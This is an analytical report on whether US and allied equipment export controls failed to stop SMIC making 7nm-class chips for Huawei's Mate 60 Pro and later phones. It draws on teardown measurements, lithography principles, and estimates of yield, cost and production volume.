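# The Huawei Mate 60 Pro and SMIC's 7nm chip: did equipment controls fail?

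## What the equipment controls were meant to stop

The Mate 60 Pro is a smartphone that Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, released on 29 August 2023. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactured it. A teardown soon identified the manufacturing process as 7nm-class. The label refers to a generation of chip manufacturing, ranked by how densely it packs transistors, and no part of the chip has to measure 7 nanometres. By the time of the phone's release, the US government had tried for more than three years to keep Huawei from obtaining chips of this class, and it had recently persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to help by restricting the machines that make them.

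The phone went on sale while Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs US export controls, was visiting China. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that American technology sanctions did not work. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Gregory Allen's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes their editorials as declaring that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". Republican members of Congress angrily demanded a full blockade of Huawei and SMIC. Raimondo replied on 19 September that the government had seen "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale, according to *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, a CSIS paper by Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch. The two sides were partly addressing different questions,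 since a country may be able to make a chip but not to make many. Judging between them requires some knowledge of how a factory makes such a chip and what each control was for.

### How 193 nm light makes a 7nm-class chip

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. They shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then etch the pattern into the material below. How close together the lines can sit depends mostly on the wavelength. For a regular pattern of lines and gaps, engineers write the limit as

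$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. SMIC's machines, called immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. With k₁ at 0.25, the formula gives a half-pitch of about 36 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm. Factories stop a little short of that limit. Semiconductor Digest described an immersion machine printing lines at a half-pitch of 38 nm, and 40 nm is easier to achieve, so one exposure gives a pitch of roughly 76 to 80 nm.

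The finest layers of a 7nm-class chip need lines roughly every 30 to 40 nm. Chipmakers can print these with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes complete EUV machines. Chipmakers can also use multi-patterning, which adds steps to get finer lines from older deep ultraviolet light.

In the common version, the chipmaker prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm and coats them with a thin, even film. Etching then removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the two sides of each line. When the chipmaker dissolves the temporary lines, two thin walls, called spacers, remain in place of each one, and the pitch is now 40 nm. Repeating the procedure with the spacers as the temporary lines reduces the pitch to 20 nm. This method was neither secret nor new in 2023. According to Nikon, the Japanese lithography company, Sam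 Sivakumar of Intel described the same sequence at a symposium in 2009, with half-pitches of 40, 20 and 10 nm.

One drawback is time, since each doubling sends the wafer through more rounds of coating, etching and cleaning. Spacers also form only plain, unbroken lines, so the chipmaker has to expose the wafer again with a "cut" mask to trim them into circuits. Schleich and Reinsch say each chip needs three to four uses of the DUV machine, but that figure makes sense only for a single fine layer, since a processor has dozens of layers. A machine that exposes the same layer three times finishes fewer wafers a month.

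Alignment is the harder problem. Spacer patterning leaves two kinds of gap, those where a temporary line once stood and those between neighbouring lines. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) noted that the second kind always accumulates the larger error. A cut mask must also land on one line without touching the next. For layers made without spacers, the chipmaker splits the pattern over two exposures, and any shift between them directly changes the gap. The machine Semiconductor Digest described placed one exposure over another to within 6 nm, or 2.6 nm under the best conditions. At a pitch of 40 nm, with gaps of 20 nm, an error of 3 nm is 15 percent of the gap. Sivakumar, speaking at another conference that Nikon reported, named misplaced edges and managing repeated exposures as the biggest challenges for the next generations of lithography.

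Defects also increase with the number of steps. If each added step ruined 1% of the dies (the pieces of wafer that each hold one chip), ten added steps would ruin nearly 10%.

Manufacturers can tolerate all this. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading contract chipmaker, was mass-producing chips on its first 7nm process by 2018 without any EUV, and added EUV later for speed and reliability. Huawei was among the first customers. Late that year, only Huawei and Apple were selling phones with 7nm processors, and TSMC made both processors. Intel has also made 7nm products without EUV, as Dick James pointed out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, written for the chip-analysis firm TechInsights. James thought politicians and the press had wrongly inferred from the EUV ban that a 7nm chip required EUV. Withholding EUV could make such a chip slower and more expensive to produce,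 but anyone who expected it to rule the chip out had misunderstood the technology.

### The controls and their stated aims

The earliest controls had little to do with chipmaking. From 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required American companies to get a licence before sending Huawei, HiSilicon and dozens of other affiliates anything subject to US export rules. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, would review applications with a presumption of denial. It acted because US prosecutors had charged Huawei with breaking sanctions on Iran and obstructing the officials who enforced them. Harjani (2023) stressed in *China's Chip Industry* that an Entity List entry is less than a ban, because the department can still approve licences.

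Huawei responded by replacing American chips with its own. HiSilicon designed them with American software, and foreign factories, above all TSMC, made them on American equipment. In May 2020, the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced a change to the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which applies US law to goods made abroad with American technology. Foreign factories using certain American machines now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips designed by HiSilicon, except for those already in production, which had to ship within 120 days. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips, and it stockpiled them. In August, the department's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* extended the controls to those chips, with the aim of restricting foreign-made chips as tightly as comparable American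 ones.

TSMC stopped making Huawei's 7nm 5G chips that September. The controls on chips clearly hurt Huawei, which had sold 240 million phones in 2019 but told investors early in 2023 that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. The controls formally bound SMIC as much as TSMC, because SMIC's factories also use American machines. But a Chinese chipmaker had far less reason to obey than a Taiwanese one, so controlling the equipment itself became important.

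The Netherlands had by then stopped EUV exports to China. Allen and Emily Benson's CSIS paper *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* dates the end of Dutch EUV licences for China to 2019, while Allen's later paper puts an informal agreement between The Hague and the Trump administration in early 2020. The legal basis was the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact whose list covers lithography machines that use a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or can resolve features of 45 nm or less. Immersion DUV machines use exactly 193 nm, and the pact's formula for resolution ignores multi-patterning. The pact therefore did not cover the machines that SMIC would use to make the Kirin 9000S.

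The US Department of Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, citing the company's ties to the Chinese military. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said the purpose was to stop SMIC from using American technology to build up China's own advanced capability. The rule itself was much narrower, with a presumption of denying licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, and case-by-case review for everything else. Hardly any items are unique to those chips, because nearly every machine that can make a 10nm chip can also make a 14nm one. Allen's industry sources told him that factories sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between these generations. The clear exception was EUV equipment, but American companies are not its principal suppliers, and the Dutch were already withholding it.

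Until 2022, US policy was to keep China a fixed distance behind, an approach known as a "sliding scale". In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body advising Congress and the president, urged the US, the Netherlands and Japan to deny China immersion DUV machines as well as EUV. It expected this to slow Chinese efforts to make 7nm or 5nm chips "at scale", a more modest goal than preventing China from making them at all. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the sliding scale. The new aim, as quoted by Schleich and Reinsch, was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

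The broadest American rules came three weeks later. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), dated 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". It named supercomputers, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems among the uses it had in mind. The restrictions covered processors and other logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below, a range that 7nm fell well within. Licences for Chinese-owned factories making such chips faced a presumption of denial, and Americans needed a licence to help those factories.

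The October rules required a licence to sell any buyer in China eleven types of tool that only advanced factories use. They put a much longer list of tools, used for both old and new generations of chips, under an end-use control, which bans a sale because of what the buyer will do with the item. SMIC could still buy those tools for a 28nm factory but not for a 14nm one. Allen thought the administration's aim was harsher than the Bureau's announcement suggested, and that it hoped to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14nm by cutting off spare parts, maintenance and advice. If Allen is right, the controls would have fallen short of that aim even if SMIC had stayed at 7nm.

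Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to introduce matching rules. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) reports that Japan's rules took effect on 23 July and added 23 categories of equipment to its control list, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September. Neither country's rules named China. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited national security, and the government noted that advanced chips can be used in military applications. A letter to parliament in March, translated in WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023), had gone further and listed three goals,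 which were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), the Dutch government would require licences for the company's NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV machines, but not for its other DUV machines. ASML expected no material effect on its finances.

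Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules could have stopped the first Kirin 9000S chips. The Dutch rules took effect three days after the phone's launch. The Japanese rules took effect five weeks before it, but a wafer on a process like SMIC's spends months in the factory. The phone is therefore evidence only about the earlier controls: the Huawei and SMIC listings, the FDPR, the refusal of EUV, and the October 2022 rules, which had been in force for less than eleven months.

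### Four tests of failure

Officials gave different aims for these controls, and what counts as failure depends on the aim. Four tests cover most of those aims.

The simplest test is whether SMIC could make a 7nm-class chip at all. The 10nm threshold set in December 2020 and the 16nm threshold set in October 2022 both imply that it should not be able to. Even for this test, the date of the rules matters, because SMIC was already selling simple 7nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, before the October rules.

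The commission's phrase "at scale" implies a test of whether SMIC could make such chips in large numbers at a cost that someone would bear. Raimondo applied this test in September 2023. The result depends partly on who pays. James observed that a state that wants the chips for self-sufficiency could "ignore the profit motive", in which case a high price would burden China's budget but not prevent production.

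Sullivan's "lead" and the Dutch goal of technological leadership both depend on how far SMIC is behind other chipmakers. Whether that gap closed depends on how it is measured. Schleich and Reinsch counted the years since TSMC had 7nm in full production and placed SMIC four to five years behind. They also noted that TSMC and Samsung were by then making 3nm chips at scale. Allen compared the most advanced process on each side and concluded that the gap had shrunk. Because the leading chipmakers keep advancing, the gap needs to be measured at more than one date.

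The last test is whether China could make AI chips at scale, which is the test closest to the military purpose that US officials kept giving. Most weapons run on older chips that no one was trying to block, and Schleich and Reinsch saw AI as the main military reason to care about 7nm. A phone processor is only indirect evidence that China could make AI chips at scale, because AI chips are far larger, so each one is more likely to have a defect and each defect wastes more silicon. But 7nm was advanced enough to make AI chips, since TSMC had used it for the A100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2020. Allen thought the phone was less important than news from two days before its launch, when the chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, said that Huawei's AI chips now matched the A100.

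A policy can fail one of these tests and pass another. Allen's paper for CSIS opened by warning that Chinese progress could show that the controls fell short of some of their aims without showing that they were strategically useless. The first claim can be tested by comparing SMIC's chip with the limits officials set. The second requires a comparison with what SMIC would have made without the controls. On that question, Allen reported that when the Dutch stopped the licences, ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC was planning to develop an EUV process with European research laboratories.

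## Identifying the chip: what the teardowns show

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro without saying who made its processor or which manufacturing process they used. Analysts found out through teardowns, in which they took the phone apart and examined the chip.

### From a phone to a process name

The analyst removes the processor from the phone's circuit board and strips off the packaging, leaving only the die. Part numbers show who designed the chip. The manufacturer is harder to identify, but TechInsights concluded from "various identifying features on the die" that SMIC had made the Kirin 9000S.

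Identifying the manufacturing process requires an electron microscope. The analyst cuts thin cross-sections of the die and photographs them. The transistors are at the bottom of each cross-section. Current runs through thin upright walls of silicon called fins, and a gate lying across the fins switches it on and off. A dozen or so layers of metal wiring sit above the transistors, with the finest wires at the bottom. Wires in neighbouring layers run at right angles, so the analyst has to cut in two directions to measure them all. The analyst measures the pitch of the fins, the gates and the lowest wires, then compares the results with chips from known processes.

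A slice can also land in the wrong place. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined a later Huawei processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis. One slice, aimed at the graphics processor, showed rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked very odd for logic. X-ray analysis revealed that the slice had hit a block of memory next to the graphics processor.

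TechInsights published its first findings within days of the phone's launch. The Kirin 9000S die measured 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5nm process in 2020. The new chip's features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process but larger than those TechInsights had seen at 5nm. The gate, fin and lower metal pitches all indicated a 7nm process, which TechInsights identified as N+2, SMIC's second 7nm-class generation.

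The two dies were almost the same size, so the one made on the coarser process had room for fewer transistors. Huawei apparently saved some of the space by cutting back on AI circuits. The Kirin 9000 had two large AI cores and a small one, while the chips made on N+2 had one of each.

TechInsights later reconstructed the hundreds of manufacturing steps in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*. Even a complete list of steps would not reveal the cost or the number of chips made. It would not reveal the yield either, because the dies that failed never went into phones. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (September 2023), Patel, Ahmad and Xie took the clean, even look of the transistors and wires as a sign of good yield. This is weak evidence, since any chip inside a working phone has already passed its tests.

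A teardown also cannot show whose machines a factory used. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning in their slices but declined to attribute any layer to EUV, because the wavelength of the light cannot be determined from the finished wires. The belief that SMIC worked without EUV therefore rests mostly on the Dutch refusal to ship the machines.

### How well the Kirin 9000S performed

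Patel and colleagues judged the chip's speed and power consumption to be comparable to those of Qualcomm phone processors one to two years old, and its built-in modem to be equal to Qualcomm's best. Their most informative comparison was of the A510, a small processor core that the British company Arm licenses to chip designers. Both the Kirin 9000S and a 2022 Qualcomm processor, which Samsung made on a 4nm-class process, contain A510 cores. Because the cores were the same, a large difference in their performance would have suggested a difference in manufacturing. Patel and colleagues found almost no difference in speed or power, and concluded that N+2 was better than most people in the West realised.

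Samsung's process was a weak benchmark, though. Patel and colleagues attributed part of the result to Samsung's poor yield, and said the same Qualcomm chip's performance varied by more than 10 percent from phone to phone. The comparison shows that N+2 was a sound process, but not that SMIC had matched TSMC.

### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC made the cryptocurrency-mining chips of 2022 on N+1, its first 7nm-class process. A mining chip is mostly one small calculating circuit repeated many times. It needs little memory and can often keep working when some copies of the circuit are defective. A phone processor combines general-purpose, graphics and AI cores with a modem and large blocks of SRAM, a fast memory that usually stores each bit in six tightly packed transistors. According to TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, N+2 was the most advanced non-EUV process able to support all these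 elements that the company had found in commercial use at a Chinese factory. The Kirin 9000S showed that SMIC could build a complete processor from 7nm-class features, which it had already printed on the simpler mining chips.

SMIC then stayed on N+2 for two years. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei's next flagship processors, the Kirin 9010 and the Kirin 9020, used it. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis* also identifies the 9020 as an N+2 chip. The fastest core ran at 2.6 GHz in the Kirin 9000S and at 2.65 GHz in the 9020, according to *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), a paper on Huawei's plans by He Tingbo, who leads the company's semiconductor business.

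The Kirin 9030 followed in late 2025, in the Mate 80 series. Observers had speculated for months about whether it would be a 5nm chip, a 6nm chip or another N+2 chip. On 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed that SMIC had made it on N+3, a denser version of its 7nm-class technology that was still "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

Ahmad and Wagner published measurements of N+3 in June 2026. For comparison, they cut up a MediaTek Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones that TSMC makes on N6. N6 is a late member of TSMC's 7nm family and uses some EUV. The table gives the main dimensions in nanometres. The N+2 figures, except the cell height, and two of the N6 wire pitches are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

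| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Lowest metal layer (M0), pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Second metal layer (M1), pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Third metal layer (M2), pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | not given | 113.4 | 107.7 |

A cell is the basic unit of chip layout, a small circuit of fixed height that designers place in rows. The last line of the table uses a common measure of density that weights two typical cells, a simple logic gate and a larger storage circuit, 60 to 40. By this measure, SMIC's third attempt at 7nm is about 5 percent denser than N6. The measurements come from a few slices of one chip from each process, so a gap that small doesn't show a real difference in density.

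SMIC needed more difficult patterning than TSMC did for N6. SMIC's M1 and M2 layers are at the limit of double patterning, a pitch of about 38 to 40 nm. Its M0 layer, at 32.5 nm, is beyond that limit and needs quadruple patterning, while the lowest wires on N6 need only double patterning. The difficulty is visible under the microscope, where the trenches for SMIC's M0 wires narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above.

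SMIC also gained some of the density through layout. It cut each transistor to two fins, which saves space but reduces drive strength. It also placed the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas N6 puts it to one side. TSMC offers designers on N6 a second set of larger, faster cells with three fins, but Ahmad and Wagner found only the compact set in the Kirin 9030.

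Gate pitch and cell height both fell by 9.5 percent from N+2, which reduces the area of a cell by about 18 percent. Huawei's mid-sized cores shrank by about 22 percent with little change in design, partly through better layout. SRAM shrank by about 19 percent, though Ahmad and Wagner regard some of that as catching up, because memory cells on N+2 were unusually large. Huawei kept the die at around 140 mm², much the same as the 9020, and used the space saved for an extra mid-sized core, larger caches and six graphics units instead of four. In two graphics tests, the new chip was 70 and 79 percent faster than the 9020.

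### Finer wires than Intel's

The 32.5 nm pitch of SMIC's lowest wires is about 10 percent tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Panther Lake, Intel's first commercial processor made on 18A, its most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner took their title from this comparison, which sounds alarming and which they call true but "cherry picked".

M0 wires are short links inside a single cell. Transistor density also depends on the gate pitch, the cell height and the layers that connect one cell to the next. Intel had less need for tight M0 wires because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. Panther Lake also relies heavily on large, fast cells that use the looser spacing. 18A itself supports an M0 pitch of 32 nm, slightly finer than SMIC's. N+3's overall density is 38 percent below that of Intel's compact cells. Comparing a single layer can also make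 SMIC's process look worse than it is. At M3, the fourth metal layer, N+3 is about 10 percent coarser than N6, which could wrongly suggest that SMIC was behind TSMC's 7nm family.

Density is also a poor guide to speed and power, where the Kirin 9030 falls furthest behind. The small, low-power core that Apple uses for light tasks is 20 percent faster at integer arithmetic than the largest core in the Kirin 9030. Apple's core draws 1 watt and Huawei's draws 4.5, so Apple's does more than five times as much work per unit of energy. The large core in Apple's M1, a laptop chip from 2020, is 57 percent faster than Huawei's at about the same power. The large core in the current M5 is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's.

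SMIC is responsible for only part of this gap. The M1's core does 35 percent more work per clock cycle, largely because of its design, and the rest of its lead comes from a higher clock speed. The effects of design and process are hard to separate completely, because a denser process gives designers more transistors for wider cores and bigger caches. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the process and Huawei's core designs. They consider Huawei's largest core about equal to a 2021 Arm design in work per clock cycle.

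### The Kirin 9050 Pro and stacked logic

Huawei responded to the slow progress in shrinking transistors by stacking circuits vertically. On 7 September 2026 it launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. The chip is the first to use what Huawei calls LogicFolding. In *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro built on Tau scaling technology*, Lin describes this as splitting computing functions across two active layers that work as one unit. Huawei bonds two dies together and joins their wiring through connections 1.5 micrometres apart. A signal that would have crossed the chip sideways can take a short vertical route instead. Shorter wires slow the signal less and waste less energy, so the chip can run faster without smaller transistors.

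Huawei advertised gains of 42 percent in overall performance and 24 percent in single-core performance. But TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) shows that the comparison was with a phone that used the Kirin 9020, so the figures include any gains the 9030 had already made. He Tingbo credits the folding with raising the fastest core's clock speed from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz and its power efficiency by 41 percent, with no change in the manufacturing process.

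Independent analysts had opened the chip within a month. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes how Geekerwan, a video channel, had a laboratory slice the processor and reconstructed its interior in 3D. The compute die was made on SMIC's N+3 process, and a second die, made on N+2, holds cache memory and input/output circuits. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed those processes. In the fastest core, most of the circuits that carry out instructions sit on the upper die, directly above their caches. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up about 8 percent of its usable area.

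Another analyst, Kurnal Insights, photographed both dies. Each measures about 121 mm², according to *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Together they contain about 241 mm² of silicon, some 70 percent more than the Kirin 9030. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) questioned how much logic Huawei had stacked, given that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. He Tingbo's paper partly answers this, describing the first version as "deliberately conservative" and saying that Huawei folded only selected critical paths.

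Huawei's most striking number is a density of 238 million transistors per mm², up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030. The second figure is already well above the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner measured for the same process. The difference lies in the formula, which He Tingbo's paper gives as

$$\text{density} = \frac{2}{\text{gate pitch} \times \text{cell height}}$$

This assumes that every position in every row holds a pair of working transistors, but real circuits leave some empty, for example to isolate one cell from the next. With the measured 57 nm and 228 nm, the formula gives 154 million for N+3, almost exactly Huawei's number. For N+2 it gives 126 million, the starting point He Tingbo quoted in KrASIA's *Huawei proposes "Tau scaling law" to extend chip advances beyond Moore's law*.

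The jump to 238 million comes from counting two layers of transistors in the same area. Each layer has 119 million, less than N+2 achieves on the same formula. A foundry's figure describes a single layer, so it can't be compared directly with the 238 million. Using the same two-layer count, Ahmad and Wagner put an AMD accelerator that stacks two TSMC dies at about 460 million in 2026, and Huawei's own roadmap at 295 million in 2031.

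Stacking still benefits the phone's user. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, estimated that the 9050 Pro cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in mobile chips from about four years to about three. It also said Huawei still has to manage problems with yield and heat in mass production.

### Did SMIC reach 5nm?

In September 2023, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei and SMIC to have "a true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026" if the restrictions stayed as they were. They said the process, which they called N+3, would use multi-patterning and fit more than 130 million transistors per mm².

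SMIC's next process, N+3, arrived in 2025 as forecast, but it was not as good as forecast. Its density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre is 13 percent below the forecast's 5nm threshold, and TechInsights also found it well behind commercial 5nm. Huawei's figure of 155 million would meet the threshold, but under Huawei's formula TSMC's N6 scores 146 million and would have to count as 5nm too. The Kirin 9050 Pro does not change this result, because its dies appear to come from N+3 and N+2. N+3 was still the densest SMIC process in the teardowns published by early October 2026.

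The forecast's condition did not hold because Washington tightened its rules in October 2023, so the miss cannot show what SMIC would have managed under the older rules. It also does not show that 5nm is out of reach without EUV. Ahmad, who worked on both the forecast and the teardown, outlined with Wagner how a future N+4 could reach about 138 million transistors per mm², matching TSMC's 5nm. SMIC would have to shrink the cell height to 198 nm and the gate pitch to 54 nm, and probably extend quadruple patterning to more layers. They thought each change was plausible by itself, but expected that combining them would take longer than the step from N+2 to N+3 and leave less margin for error.

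## Estimating yield, cost and volume

US officials doubted that SMIC could make 7nm-class chips in large numbers, though they did not dispute that it had made one. Raimondo made her remark about production at scale at a House hearing, in reply to Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman from California, who told her that the phone's launch had "bushwhacked" her. According to the House transcript, she said that the news had upset her, and called the lack of evidence that SMIC could produce at scale the "only good news if there is any". She was describing what her department knew three weeks after the launch, and did not claim to know that SMIC couldn't do it.

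Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, later told a House Foreign Affairs panel that "neither the performance nor yields may match the market of the device". Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips* took the quotation from Bloomberg. Kendler added that the chip performed worse than Huawei's chips from years earlier and that the controls were slowing China down. The comparison with Huawei's 5nm processor of 2020 is fair, but the remark about yield is harder to judge without a number. Another senior official called the process "low-yield", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law*, but that could mean 10 percent or 60 percent, and much of the dispute depends on which.

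Hogan (2023) argued in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, that SMIC probably could not mass-produce the chip. Her evidence was that the Mate 60 Pro had sold out almost immediately and seemed to be available only in limited quantities. She also cited analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who thought that SMIC's 7nm volume was "very small" and that Huawei might be using processors stockpiled from TSMC in some phones.

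Empty shelves are poor evidence of low production, because any phone sells out if enough people want it. The stockpile theory rested partly on memory chips that some buyers found in their phones, which came from SK Hynix, a South Korean company that had stopped selling to Huawei. But a phone can contain old memory chips and a new processor. Huawei could not have stockpiled a TSMC version of the Kirin 9000S, because the teardowns had identified it as a new chip made by SMIC.

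### Rival estimates of yield

Neither SMIC nor Huawei published a yield, so outsiders had to estimate it. Patel and colleagues attributed the lowest estimate, 10 percent, to unnamed "pundits" and dismissed it as nonsense, without saying what it was based on. Industry sources told Allen, for his CSIS paper, that the yield was roughly 50 percent. According to Hogan, some research firms put it below 50 percent, while TechInsights analysts put it above, judging by the good condition of the chips they had examined.

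Patel and colleagues were the most optimistic. Their sources in China had made "a few soft remarks" that the yield was good, and allegedly put the defect density, D0, at about 0.14 fatal defects per square centimetre. They admitted that hearsay was not enough, and also cited the clean look of the cross-sections and how little the chip's performance varied from phone to phone.

This argument depends on how manufacturers sort finished chips. A chip can have no broken transistors and still fail because it is too slow or uses too much power. If too many chips fail this way, the manufacturer can relax the limits, but then phones of the same model will differ noticeably in performance. Posts on Chinese forums suggested that Mate 60 Pros differed very little, but Patel and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet tested many phones under the same conditions.

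A defect density can be turned into a yield with a simple model. If fatal defects fall at random, a die of area A (in square centimetres) has A × D0 of them on average, and the chance that it has none is

$$\text{yield} = e^{-A D_0}$$

The Kirin 9000S has an area of 1.07 cm², so a defect density (D0) of 0.14 per cm² gives a yield of about 86 percent. A yield of 50 percent implies a D0 of about 0.65, and 10 percent implies 2.15. Patel and colleagues put the D0 of TSMC's 5nm and 6nm processes at about half of SMIC's 0.14, which would give a yield of about 93 percent for a die of this size.

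The 50 and 86 percent estimates may be compatible. The formula covers only fatal defects, and Patel and colleagues called the share of working chips that also meet the speed and power limits "the more important, unknown metric". If 86 percent of dies had no fatal defect and 58 percent of those met the limits, the overall yield would be about 50 percent.

### What each estimate implies

Allen assumed that each wafer holds 550 Kirin dies and costs $10,000, roughly what Apple had paid TSMC for 7nm wafers. He reported that analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers expected the company to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with SMIC-made processors. The table combines those figures with the three yields.

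| Yield | Implied D0 (per cm²) | Good dies per wafer | Wafers per month for 60 million phones a year | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.14 | 474 | 10,600 | $21 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 275 | 18,200 | $36 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 55 | 91,000 | $182 |

One of Allen's sources put SMIC's combined capacity for 14nm and 7nm chips at 35,000 wafers per month (WPM) in 2023, with about a third devoted to 7nm. About 11,700 WPM would be enough for 66 million phones a year at a yield of 86 percent, 38 million at 50 percent and fewer than 8 million at 10 percent. Raimondo would therefore have been right that SMIC could not produce at scale if the yield was 10 percent, but Huawei could still have had a large phone business at 50 percent, which is a poor yield by industry standards.

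Critics also thought the chip was uneconomic. Yang, an observer quoted in Fortune (2023), said of the Chinese companies, "You're probably losing money on every chip you make". The table can't show whether this is true, because its $10,000 wafer price is one that TSMC charged, and SMIC's own costs were probably higher. The table also leaves out design, packaging and testing. But even if a wafer cost $20,000, the silicon would cost $73 per chip at a yield of 50 percent. Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a research company in Tokyo, estimated in 2022 that Apple was paying TSMC $46 for a 5nm chip and $110 for a 4nm one.

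A subsidy could easily cover the extra cost of a low yield. At $10,000 a wafer, a yield of 50 percent adds about $15 to the cost of each chip compared with 86 percent, or some $900 million a year for 60 million phones. Allen calculated that $4.2 billion a year would pay for every wafer from a 7nm factory running at 35,000 WPM, and cited a Reuters report that China was preparing a new $40 billion fund for its chip industry. Even a yield of 10 percent would add less than $10 billion a year, which a determined government could pay. The shortage of machines would be harder to solve with money, because making the same number of chips at that yield would take 91,000 WPM, almost eight times SMIC's estimated 7nm capacity.

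### What Huawei sold

These estimates can be checked against later sales. On 13 October 2026, at Huawei's first chip briefing in six years, Xu Songyu, who manages its processors for phones and other wireless devices, said the company had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*). VnExpress' *Huawei vượt mốc sản xuất 100 triệu chip Kirin* (2026) reported the figure as 100 million chips. Both figures include tablets and other devices as well as phones, and some of the chips may come from older processes.

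One hundred million products over the 37 months since the Mate 60 Pro's launch is about 2.7 million a month. If each contained one die like the Kirin 9000S, SMIC would have needed about 5,600 WPM at a yield of 86 percent, 9,700 at 50 percent or 48,500 at 10 percent. The last figure is more than twice the output reported for all of China's advanced factories in early 2026. Even if only half the products used 7nm-class chips, a 10 percent yield would have required over 24,000 WPM, which still exceeds that output. Some early batch may have had the 10 percent yield that pundits claimed, but the average cannot have been that low.

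It is harder to tell from sales volumes whether the yield was 50 or 86 percent. Huawei's later phone processors are about 30 percent larger than the Kirin 9000S. If every die had been 140 mm², the number of wafers needed would have risen to about 7,700 per month at a defect density (D0) of 0.14 per cm² and 15,700 at 0.65. SMIC could plausibly have produced either number, although the higher one would have left little capacity for anything else.

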